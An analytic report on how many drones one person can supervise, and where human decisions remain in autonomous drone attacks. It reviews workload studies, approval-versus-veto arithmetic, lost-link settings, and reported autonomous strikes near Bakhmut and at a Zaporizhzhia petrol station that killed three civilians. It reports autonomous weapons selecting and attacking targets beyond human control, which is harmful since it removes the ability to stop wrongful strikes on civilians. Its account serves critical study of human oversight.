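Workload is the share of a person's capacity that a task takes up. Researchers usually measure it by asking the person doing the task. The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. The Bedford scale, developed for pilots, uses yes-or-no questions about spare mental capacity to reach a rating from 1 to 10. Sensors can also track heart rate, breathing or speech without interrupting the work. Too little workload can be as harmful as too much,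 because people with nothing to do lose concentration.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In one test, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the display and ask the operator questions such as which drones have stopped and why. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. In a simpler method, operators rate their own understanding, the attention they had available and the attention the task demanded. The score is understanding plus available attention, minus demand.

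Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a 1998 comparison in which the freeze test measured what people knew, while self-ratings more closely reflected how confident they felt. The freeze test is therefore the better evidence for people supervising weapons.

### One commander and about 100 robots

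DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), in which teams of engineers deployed swarms in mock towns that the U.S. military uses for training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the people who commanded one team's swarm during the sixth and last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

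The swarm consisted of small wheeled robots and four-rotor drones costing about $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days of the study, the team had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles ready, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander directed in the same way. On one of those days, the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the following period was 103, but only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles.

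The mission had three phases. The vehicles surveyed the outside of buildings in the town for information, followed up what they had found to locate a high-value target, and then secured the target. Printed codes on walls and boxes represented hostile fighters, civilians, explosive devices and useful clues. Some codes came with a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

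The commander sat in a room out of sight of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset, which showed them as symbols in a three-dimensional model of the town. The team had prepared a plan before the mission, and the commander could release it phase by phase. The commander could also give new orders, such as to survey a particular building, and let software pick suitable vehicles nearby. In an interview that accompanied Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams said a single person would have to be responsible for drone deliveries at scale. According to the university, she also compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

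"One person" here means the commander who gives the swarm orders. Other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents in the field and set up the software that passed on the commander's orders. When many drones had returned "neutralised", someone had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived them. The researcher running the study relayed walkie-talkie messages to and from the commander. An army estimating how many soldiers such a swarm needs would have to count most of these people too.

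Only two people served as commander during the study. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. Their results show that experts can do the job with a system they know very well, but an ordinary soldier who has had a short course might do much worse.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues collected workload data in 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these measurements to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers took a typical value for visual workload from an existing model. Every five seconds, they combined these estimates into a score from 0 to 100,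 counting 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

The exact scores should be treated with some caution. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average of the good readings. Microphone data were missing for some shifts. The neural networks had been trained on data from a different task, supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Sudden rises within a shift are more informative than a small difference between scores, such as 58 and 61.

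Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload, or about 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. None showed underload. Adams and colleagues give the overload figure as 3.19 per cent, which is the number of overload estimates divided by the number of normal ones. The score reached the overload range at least once in eight of the 12 shifts.

Given these figures, the researchers could write that workload crossed the threshold "frequently" and still conclude that one person can do the job. Most shifts included some overload, but it rarely lasted long, and the vehicles kept working in the meantime. A commander who fell behind for two minutes could catch up later because little went wrong while the vehicles surveyed another wall or flew home by themselves. With armed drones, a supervisor might have less than two minutes to stop a strike.

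The commander's busiest day was 16 November, when distinguished visitors came to watch. The team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16 per cent) were in the overload range, compared with 57 of 1,216 (5 per cent) in the rest of the shift.

Launching so many vehicles together caused traffic jams above and around the launch area. The commander usually gave the vehicles time to find their own way out, but with an audience watching, the commander stepped in early and wrote new orders to get them moving, which increased workload. The study's highest workload score, 70.23, came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been "neutralised".

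The longest unbroken overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were out of action and how many drones needed new batteries. The overload therefore came more from checking the vehicles' status than from sending out a large swarm.

Stress probably raised some of the readings. Before the visitors' shift, the commander rated their stress at 7 out of 7. The estimate of physical workload then rose into the overload range although the commander was hardly moving, presumably because nerves and exercise produce similar heart readings. The commander's own workload ratings were lower than the sensor-based estimates in eight of 13 comparisons, including all those made while the visitors were watching. It is not fully clear from the study whether the sensors overestimated the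 workload or the commander underestimated it.

The number of vehicles seemed to matter even less in a shift the next day. Strong winds and a failing radio network kept the swarm on the ground for a long time. When the commander launched two drones as a test, the headset did not display the order properly. The commander repaired the display on the spot, and the commander's estimated workload reached overload with two drones in use. This commander had helped build the software, and someone who had not might have been unable to make the repair.

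These results partly support Scharre's view that the size of a swarm hardly matters when one order covers all of it, since the commanders could launch dozens of vehicles at once. The results also support Verbruggen's warning about keeping track of the members afterwards, because the hardest moments came when the commander had to sort out individual vehicles. Adams and colleagues measured workload, not how accurately the commanders knew what the swarm was doing, so a successful mission could have included long periods in which they had lost track of much of it. In comments published in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams said she was not calling the work "a final solution".

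### Five, ten and fifteen drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested what operators knew about their drones. FleetScape is a mixed-reality display, which places computer graphics in the user's view of the real room. It shows a miniature city with the drones flying through it, along with a flat map and a board listing each drone's status. The operator can watch the whole fleet, change one drone's route, or take over and fly it by hand.

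Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, used the display to inspect five buildings in a simulator. They had seven minutes to cover as many of 532 inspection points as possible while keeping the drones safe, for example by flying a drone to open space after it lost its satellite signal. Each pilot did this with five, ten and fifteen drones, in varying order. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session to ask the pilots what was happening.

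Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated the fan-out from trials with three other pilots. They used a version of the formula that divides the average time from one required interaction to the next by the average interaction time. In the earlier example, this is 120 ÷ 20, which also gives six. Each simulated drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. Launching a recharged drone took only five seconds, while flying one by hand took 38 and planning a new route took 51.

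By this estimate, five drones would take up about 47 per cent of a pilot's time, ten drones 94 per cent and fifteen drones 142 per cent. If the formula predicted awareness well, the pilots should have coped with ten drones and started to struggle between ten and fifteen. The table shows the average results.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
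| Knowledge of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (-5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the number of drones rose from five to ten, the pilots' knowledge of individual drones dropped sharply, even though they should still have had just enough time for all of them. Their knowledge of the mission as a whole hardly changed. With ten drones, a pilot could still say which buildings were nearly finished but was much worse at saying which drones had stopped and why. A supervisor of armed drones would need that knowledge of individual drones to notice that one was heading for the wrong place.

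A commander who looked only at output would have seen little sign of this when the fleet grew from five drones to ten, because each drone covered almost as many points as before. Output per drone fell in fleets of fifteen, but that may be partly because the drones were running out of points to cover. They covered about 480 of the 532 on average.

The pilots also had time to improve routes and choose which buildings to finish first when they supervised five drones, but with fifteen, most left the drones to the autopilot and dealt only with alarms. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five but said "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator". Some pilots wanted to group the drones and supervise the groups, which would bring the job closer to commanding a swarm.

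Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper bound and consider five to ten more practical. Radio delays, poor video and the fear of a real crash would make each interaction longer outside the simulator. The study had only six pilots, and they differed widely, so a bigger study could easily produce different averages. But the gap between keeping the fleet busy and knowing the state of each drone is plausible, and it fits the trouble OFFSET commanders had working out which vehicles were still active.

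### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Most experiments keep the number of drones fixed during a task, but a real swarm loses members to faults and enemy fire and may receive reinforcements. Hunt and colleagues ran two online studies, with 16 and 18 participants, to test how such changes affect the person watching.

Participants watched seven-second videos of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map as a flock. One drone disappeared partway through each video, and participants had to say what colour it was. They also rated their mental workload from 1 to 7 after each video. The first study used between four and 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one video to the next. The second used between eight and 24, with changes of up to 16.

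Participants tended to report a higher workload when the swarm was slightly smaller than in the previous video than when its size had not changed. For example, 10 drones felt harder after a video of 12 than after another video of 10. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue" because the effort of the larger swarm seems to linger. After a small increase, reported workload was the same or a little lower than when the size had not changed. Small changes in swarm size had little effect on how often participants named the right colour.

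When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the lingering effect on workload faded, but participants were less accurate after an increase, and more accurate after a decrease, than when the number had stayed the same. Several described large increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but in their graphs the difference in workload got smaller as the jumps grew. They still regard the prediction as supported, because they think a large change shocks people into a mental "reset". That explanation is possible, but it doesn't follow from the prediction as worded in their introduction. They also report only graphs with error margins and no significance tests, so the patterns may be weaker than they look.

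Based on these findings, designers could add drones a few at a time. The researchers also suggest making some changes large to clear the lingering effort, although this seems risky because a sudden increase also made people less accurate. A swarm of one-way attack drones shrinks with every strike, so the effort that lingers after small losses would be more relevant to its supervisor. Nobody has yet shown that this effect occurs in missions longer than a few seconds.

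### Warnings on the screen and on the skin

Another way to help supervisors is to give them information through a sense other than sight. Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 participants, who monitored one self-driving car or one self-flying drone at a time in a simulator. They saw the surroundings on screens, felt vibrations from a vest with 40 small motors, or received both. The position of a vibration on the body showed where a hazard was coming from.

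After about ten seconds of quiet travel, up to three other vehicles converged on the one the participant was watching. Participants then reported, with no time limit, how many had come, from where and in what order. Afterwards they rated their own situation awareness and workload, and the published results consist of these ratings.

For the drone, the average awareness score was 15.98 with screens alone and 21.52 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. For the car, it rose from 21.28 with screens alone to 23.69 with the vest alone and 25.45 with both. (The paper's text gives 23.69 for the screens and vest together, but the component scores add up to 25.45.) The vest did not noticeably change workload for the drone or the car. Of the components of awareness, only understanding improved reliably, and only when participants had both the screens and the vest.

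Participants reported less awareness and more workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car, probably because hazards could come from above and below as well as from the sides. But the drone task also had 14 possible hazard positions instead of eight and a more complicated set of vibrations, so the experiment cannot show that flight itself was the cause.

Nobody in the study watched more than one vehicle at once, so it does not give a number of drones per person and is only indirectly relevant to fan-out. If a supervisor can tell from a vibration which drone needs help, that drone may spend less time waiting, and waiting reduced the limit from six drones to three in the example. But a vest that can point to three approaching vehicles may become confusing when 20 drones send warnings. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard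 but confused people when there were several, so they switched to simple pulses.

### Decisions to use force

OFFSET came closest to testing a decision to use force. The commander's vehicles could "secure" hostile fighters and disable explosive devices, and the commander chose when to start the mission phase aimed at the high-value target. But a printed code identified every person and object in the town. Software looked up the code and triggered the vehicle's response, so the commander did not have to decide from an unclear picture whether someone was a fighter or a civilian.

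None of the three experiments from 2026 involved force. Xu and colleagues, who had pilots inspect buildings, exclude military and emergency missions from their conclusions. Participants in Hunt and colleagues' study looked for a missing drone, and those in Wang and colleagues' study reported approaching vehicles. The researchers knew the correct answer to each task in advance, but whether to attack a particular person may depend on facts that neither the supervisor nor the software has.

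The most important interaction time for lethal swarms, the time a person takes to judge a possible target, remains unmeasured. If each judgment took two minutes and the drones could operate unattended for 100 seconds, the operator's fan-out, or the number of drones they could supervise, would be 100 ÷ 120 + 1 = 1.8, which rounds down to one drone. The same operator might still be able to launch and move 100 drones with a few orders. Experiments would need to give supervisors several doubtful targets at once, including some they should refuse to attack, and record their mistakes and how long the other drones had to wait.

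They would also need to last longer. FleetScape's sessions took seven minutes. The OFFSET shifts ran for up to three and a half hours, but their commanders were busy enough that their estimated workload was never too low. A soldier supervising drones might watch them circle for hours and then have only moments to decide whether to strike.

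## Where in an attack a person can still decide

People start making decisions about a drone attack when they plan it, long before the strike. As the attack goes on, they learn more about the target but have less time to act on what they learn. After launch, they also need a working radio link to change anything.

### From the plan to the strike

Suppose an officer wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from using a road that passes a village. Twelve drones are ready, and one soldier will supervise them.

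The officer first chooses a stretch of road to search, a time limit of 40 minutes and armoured vehicles as the permitted type of target. At this point the officer can still decide everything, including whether to attack, but knows only what maps and earlier reconnaissance show. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts limits on the weapon and on where people use it as forms of human control, alongside supervision during use. She also describes how an interface can help. The operator enters a target's coordinates, and the system returns its own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

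These limits can't cover everything. The officer is in effect predicting what will be on the road for the next 40 minutes, and a bus could arrive after 35. Limiting targets to armoured vehicles doesn't separate a tank on its way to attack from one whose crew is climbing out to surrender. A smaller area and a shorter time make such surprises less likely, but they also make the drones less likely to find a target.

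The officer can also attach conditions. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay from *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of drones that may strike armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor but need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The essay recommends that commanders also specify prohibited actions and the conditions for aborting the mission. Commanders have to be more exact with drones than with human subordinates, who can ask what an order means or recognise that it no longer makes sense.

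Launch is the last point at which the officer can cancel the attack without a radio link. By then there may be a newer picture of the road, but nobody has seen the vehicles that the drones will find. If the officer has doubts, keeping twelve drones on the ground is much easier than recalling them later.

While the drones search, the supervisor can move the search area, shorten the mission or remove a type of target from the list. The supervisor sees the drones' positions, their camera images and anything the software has marked as a possible target. If the software does not mark a family walking beside the road, the supervisor may notice them only by happening to check the right camera.

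When a drone proposes a target, a person can judge an actual vehicle for the first time in the attack, instead of a description of one. The supervisor can accept the target, refuse it or ask for another look. Being able to aim the camera helps with this decision. Puscas cites studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", so designers built interfaces that spared them from steering the aircraft.

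During the final approach, the supervisor's view of the target usually gets clearer as the drone gets closer, but less time is left to act on it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish demonstration in which a small drone flew at about 20 metres per second, according to its developer. At that speed, a supervisor who notices a person near the target when the drone is 300 metres away has less than 15 seconds to stop the attack or move the point of impact.

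An order to call off an attack works only if it arrives while the drone can still turn away. The drone also needs somewhere safe to go, which someone should have chosen beforehand. In a swarm, the order must also stop other drones from attacking the same target. Otherwise, the software might reassign the target to a second drone, as Nemyx does when a drone is lost.

After the strike, the supervisor can find out what the drone hit, cancel further attacks on the same target and correct the limits for the remaining drones. A one-way drone destroys its camera when it strikes, so another drone usually has to inspect the result. Records from before the strike survive only if the drone transmitted them or somebody recovers its memory. Tom's Hardware describes a Swedish Air Force demonstration in which the developer, Scaleout Systems, cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory. The computer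 stored its detections and sent them when the connection returned, with critical alerts before routine data. A reusable drone could do the same after it flew out of a jammed area, but a one-way drone might be destroyed before it could reconnect.

### Approval and veto when time is short

The officer also has to choose whether the supervisor must approve every strike ("in the loop") or can only veto strikes ("on the loop"). With a veto, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it within the time available, called the veto window.

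Suppose all twelve drones each propose a target within the same minute, and the chance to attack or to stop an attack ends with that minute. A proper review takes 15 seconds, so the supervisor can review at most four targets. The other eight drones do not attack if each attack needs the supervisor's approval, but they attack unreviewed targets if the supervisor only has a veto.

Suppose one of the four reviewed targets is a farm vehicle, so the supervisor refuses it. If one in four of the remaining eight targets is also wrong, those eight include two more mistakes and six armoured vehicles. The table compares the results, assuming the supervisor judges every reviewed target correctly.

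| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks after a review | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks without a review | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 0 | 2 |
| Armoured vehicles not attacked | 6 | 0 |

Because each attack needs approval, the officer misses six chances to hit an armoured vehicle. Reviewing all twelve possible targets takes three minutes. Some of the missed chances may be recovered, because a drone with enough battery can keep following a vehicle until the officer is free. But an armoured vehicle that gets away can kill soldiers later, so not attacking isn't automatically the safe choice.

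Under veto, the officer hits all nine armoured vehicles and two targets that the supervisor would have refused. Nobody can reverse those two attacks, and if the targets were a bus and an ambulance, the harm could far outweigh the advantage of six more hits. The supervisor had authority to stop both attacks, so calling the system "human-supervised" would be accurate but misleading.

Delays further reduce a supervisor's power to veto. If a stop order takes five seconds to reach a drone and turn it away, the supervisor has to finish each review by the 55th second. That leaves time for three full reviews instead of four, so nine drones attack without review. If each attack needed the supervisor's approval instead, a similar delay would mean one more missed attack.

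An enemy could exploit either default with decoys, such as wooden tanks. If drones need a supervisor's approval to strike, the decoys would use up the supervisor's time while real tanks drove past. If drones strike unless the supervisor vetoes it, the military would waste them on decoys, which is expensive but harms nobody unless civilians are nearby.

The supervisor could get through all twelve targets by spending five seconds on each instead of 15. A person would then decide on every attack, but without properly reviewing any of the targets. How well people judge targets, even with enough time, is a separate problem.

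Three supervisors could give all twelve targets a full review within the minute. The officer could also have the software hold some drones back, so that no more than four targets come up for review in any minute. Both solutions make swarms less attractive, because the first requires more people and the second slows the mass attack.

The Foreign Affairs essay predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". The example shows why this could happen, since requiring approval let six of nine armoured vehicles escape. But it also shows that the number of targets missed depends on how many appear at once, how long they stay and how many supervisors there are. At four targets a minute, none would have escaped because of the approval requirement. To support such a general claim, the essay would need to compare forces that use approval with forces that use veto, which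 it does not do.

A mixed rule might be more practical. Suppose five of the twelve targets are within 500 metres of the village school and need the supervisor's approval. The other seven are on open road, and the drones may attack them unless the supervisor objects. If the supervisor spent the minute on the targets near the school, four would be reviewed and the fifth would wait for approval, but the seven attacks on the open road would go ahead unreviewed. The rule directs the supervisor's attention to where the officer expects civilians, so it fails if civilians are somewhere else.

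Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich object to approval for a different reason. They consider it virtually impossible to keep a human in the loop in a swarm without central control, because operators can hardly follow what the drones are deciding among themselves. This is convincing for how a swarm divides up an area, but less so for the strike itself, because each drone could still hold its fire until a person approved its request, however the swarm had decided to send it there.

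### One approval for a whole group

A supervisor could also approve all twelve targets with a single command. If the screen lists them with small pictures and the supervisor looks at the list for 15 seconds before approving, each target gets an average of 1.25 seconds. Looking at each picture for 15 seconds would take three minutes, and the single command would then save only eleven clicks. Group approval therefore saves much time only if it replaces most of the individual reviews.

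A human is still in the loop by the do-nothing test, because no drone attacks without the command. But the test does not show whether the supervisor looked at each target. In the example, group approval would lead to twelve attacks, including one on the farm vehicle, a mistake that individual review would have caught. Even a veto would have reduced the number to eleven.

Group approval sacrifices less human judgment if the targets belong together. If a drone has followed four tanks in a column for ten minutes, a supervisor who has watched them has good reason to decide on all four at once. There is less reason to do so for twelve unrelated vehicles spread along a road. The supervisor would also need a way to remove one vehicle from the group without cancelling the rest.

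Approving an attack on four particular tanks limits it to those tanks, whereas approving "all armoured vehicles on this road" also covers vehicles that arrive later, which the supervisor has never seen. The second approval is in effect another order to search for a permitted type of target, and the supervisor has given up the chance to judge the actual targets.

Approval for a group of targets can also go out of date. If the drones attack one after another, the last strike might come several minutes after the approval. By then a rescue crew may have reached the first burning vehicle. The officer could let the approval expire after a minute, or require a new one whenever people appear near a target. Companies that advertise that one operator can control many drones, such as Shield AI, seldom explain such details.

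### When contact is lost

Jamming can take away a person's ability to approve or veto an attack. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or deceive their control links within minutes. When they lose contact, drones on both sides increasingly fall back on onboard programming and continue until contact returns or the mission is complete.

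Someone therefore has to decide before launch what a drone should do without contact. The table compares four possible settings. The last column shows when a person last had a say in any attack that follows.

| Setting | What the drone does | Main disadvantage | Last human decision on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home or back to where it had contact | The enemy can protect a target by jamming | A new decision after contact returns |
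| Wait | Circles and holds its fire | The battery runs down and the target may leave | A new decision after contact returns |
| Abort | Gives up the mission and comes down in a chosen place | The army may lose the drone | No attack follows |
| Continue | Carries on with its task | Nobody can call it off | Approval of the target, or launch if there was none |

If a drone loses contact with its operator, having it return keeps the decision with a person and may save the drone. But the drone has to find its way without satellite signals, and soldiers have to receive an aircraft with a live warhead. Waiting makes sense if the interruption is likely to be short, as when a hill blocks the signal. Battery life limits how long the drone can wait, so it also needs a setting for what to do when the battery gets low.

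Aborting suits one-way drones, which are not meant to return. But a drone that comes down in a town could injure someone even if it has disarmed its warhead. The officer needs to choose an empty field or a stretch of water beforehand, and the drone has to be able to reach it.

Continuing the attack after the link fails offers the best chance of hitting the target, and jamming no longer protects the enemy. The effect on human control depends on when the link fails. If the supervisor has already approved a particular tank, the drone is carrying out a human decision, although nobody can change that decision if civilians approach. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine have so far used machine vision at scale only in this way, to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it.

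If a drone loses its link before finding a target and continues its mission, its software will choose the target. The supervisor can no longer approve or veto that choice, or narrow the search area. The only human control left is the search area, time limit and permitted target type that the officer set before launch. The decision to launch then becomes a decision to attack whatever fits those limits, including things nobody had thought of.

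Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch still counts, at least for legal liability. This is right if the drone loses contact immediately after launch. But if the link holds for a while, the supervisor may have approved a target or moved the search area after launch, so the last human decision that counts is the last one the drone received before it was jammed.

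The lost-contact setting can override the approval rule. Suppose the link to the twelve drones fails after 30 seconds, when the supervisor has reviewed two targets. If drones without approval have to wait, the other ten hold their fire. If they may attack on their own, all ten do, even though the officer chose a system that requires approval for every strike. A buyer who wants to know whether a human controls such a system has to ask about both settings.

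An officer could combine settings so that a drone that loses its link continues to a target if a person has already approved it, but otherwise waits for three minutes and then returns. A person would still have to approve the target, and the drone would be less vulnerable to jamming in the last stretch of its flight. However, the supervisor could not call off the attack if a civilian walked up to the target after the link failed.

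Good planning can sometimes prevent jamming from cutting contact. The Foreign Affairs essay describes a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, in which pilots in separate places watched shared video feeds and coordinated ground vehicles and drones by hand. They lost no machines to Russian jamming, which the essay attributes to careful planning and disciplined communications. The assault shows that having drones continue without contact is not the only answer to jamming, although one success does not establish that others could repeat it against heavier jamming.

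### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In the best-known Ukrainian case, the operators apparently chose to give up contact with the drones. New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that a test two years earlier had used fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, according to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

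Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that Ukraine had sent ten four-rotor drones to the front in what their makers called "Terminator Mode". He said the drones searched for targets and attacked them without any human input. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his main statements.

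He also said that there was no connection to the drones and no video. The operators could not approve a target, watch the final approach or call off an attack. People later checked the area with piloted drones and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads this as at least two dead combatants, which is reasonable, though the phrase is vague.

People had chosen the area and decided to launch. If "everything" is accurate, they had set no limit on the type of target. Whether the drones attacked only soldiers would then have depended on who else was there. The heavy fighting around Chasiv Yar may have given the operators good reason to think the area was empty of civilians, but the published accounts do not explain how they checked or how long the drones were allowed to search.

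It is also slightly unclear when a person made the last decision. Tom's Hardware describes drones that left for the front with the autonomous mode already on. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says they cut their communications link and then searched for targets, which might mean someone switched the mode on during the flight. In either case, nobody could intervene once the search had begun.

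The evidence for the test is weak because it comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who made the claim two years after the event and works in an industry that profits from interest in such weapons. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially does not use weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. This gives Kokhanovskyy a reason to keep quiet about a real test, so his account is a little more believable because he spoke. A later statement by the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported by Meduza, also makes it a little more believable. He said that the Ukrainian armed forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

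The lack of a video link made the test notable, but it also makes the test hard to confirm. The piloted drones could show that two soldiers were dead, but not what the autonomous drones had detected, in what order they had attacked or whether something else had killed the men. Small Wars Journal points out that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators.

Small Wars Journal and Castellanos-Jankiewicz call the ten drones a swarm, but nothing in Kokhanovskyy's quoted statements shows that the drones exchanged information or adjusted to one another. They may have searched the same ground separately. Tom's Hardware mentions an academic who concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. Without knowing how many targets were in the area, nobody can tell whether human pilots would have done better, though two soldiers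 and a truck seem a modest result for ten drones.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*).

For an investigation published on 24 August, The New York Times interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined wreckage. They believe the Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. Software was then to pick the exact target from the camera picture, probably the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and hit the wall.

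If this account is right, people chose the place, the type of target and the moment of launch, but could not change anything afterwards. The drone had no antenna for an operator's commands, so there was no control link for Ukraine to jam, and the Russians could not call the drone back when civilians were at the petrol station.

The software's choice of target may not have caused the deaths directly, since the drone never reached the tanks. A supervisor who approved the tanks as a target from a picture and then lost contact would not have prevented the crash. A pilot who had live video and could still abort during the final approach might have seen the building or the people and turned the drone away. But the operators had already accepted a great danger to civilians when they chose to attack a petrol station in a city.

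Meduza reports evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. One was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the system was supposed to attack.

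Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna would not prove that the drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a pre-programmed route. Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that the photographs showed its computer, but that does not prove autonomous targeting either, because the computer is a civilian device that costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses, including navigation. The strongest evidence for autonomous target selection is the code, and the published accounts rely on Ukrainian experts to say what it contains.

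The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Part of the case therefore depends on the assumption that this drone was built like the others. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how people see Russian weapons, which is a reason to have independent experts examine the code, but not a reason to dismiss what the investigators found.

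It is fairly well established that no operator was controlling the drone when it crashed, and plausible but less certain that its software was looking for propane tanks. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, thinks that if the findings are confirmed, the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider reports her view without that condition.

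The six drones may not have been a swarm. If none of them was transmitting, they were probably not exchanging information by radio, and the Russians may just have launched them at the same time. The case is therefore evidence about drones without an operator link, but it provides little evidence about how a swarm would behave.

### A Swedish test with a pilot standing by

A Swedish demonstration in early 2026 came much closer to supervisory control, although headlines described a drone choosing its own target. Scaleout Systems supplied the software, and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors supplied a cheap attack drone designed to search an area before striking. According to Tom's Hardware, people set the mission's parameters and started it with a button. The drone searched the area, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive.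 A pilot stood by as a safeguard.

People had also specified the type of target, an armoured engineering vehicle, and the software found and selected one. The headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Tom's Hardware mentions only "human-set parameters", so it is unclear what the map showed. If it marked the area to search, people had limited both where and what the drone could attack.

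The main difference from the cases in Ukraine is that a pilot was ready to take over. Nobody had to approve the strike, but a human was on the loop as long as the pilot had a working link. Tom's Hardware also reports that the drone could complete its mission without communication. If the link had broken, the attack would still have gone ahead under the same software, with the pilot out of the loop.

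The drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, and the whole mission took less than 320, which left at most about 120 seconds for everything afterward, including the flight to the target. A pilot watching one drone could have spent 15 seconds reviewing its target and still had time to stop the attack. If twelve such drones had proposed targets at the same time, the pilot could have reviewed no more than eight of them at 15 seconds each.

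The available figures come mostly from the developer, which has an interest in making its product look capable. The test took place on a range in peacetime, and the organisers chose the vehicles. NATO's role was smaller than the headlines suggest. Its programme for new technology companies gave Scaleout's project 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, but NATO has not ordered the drone, and no one has used it in combat. The demonstration is good evidence that a drone can carry out this sequence under prepared conditions. It provides little evidence about how well a person could stop a wrong attack by a swarm, because the pilot supervised only one drone and knew which vehicle to expect.

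## Why supervisors miss the machine's errors

A supervisor with a working link and plenty of time can still approve a wrong target. Suppose a drone's software labels a farm vehicle as an armoured vehicle, and the supervisor has to approve or reject the strike. The supervisor may accept the label because the software has been right all day, or miss the error after six hours at the screen. The supervisor may also have forgotten how the two kinds of vehicle differ from above, or may see only a red symbol and no picture. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

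### Trust, attention, skill and information

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. A supervisor who approves a strike on a farm vehicle because the software wrongly marked it as a target makes an error of commission. Failing to notice a family beside the road because the software did not mark them is an error of omission.

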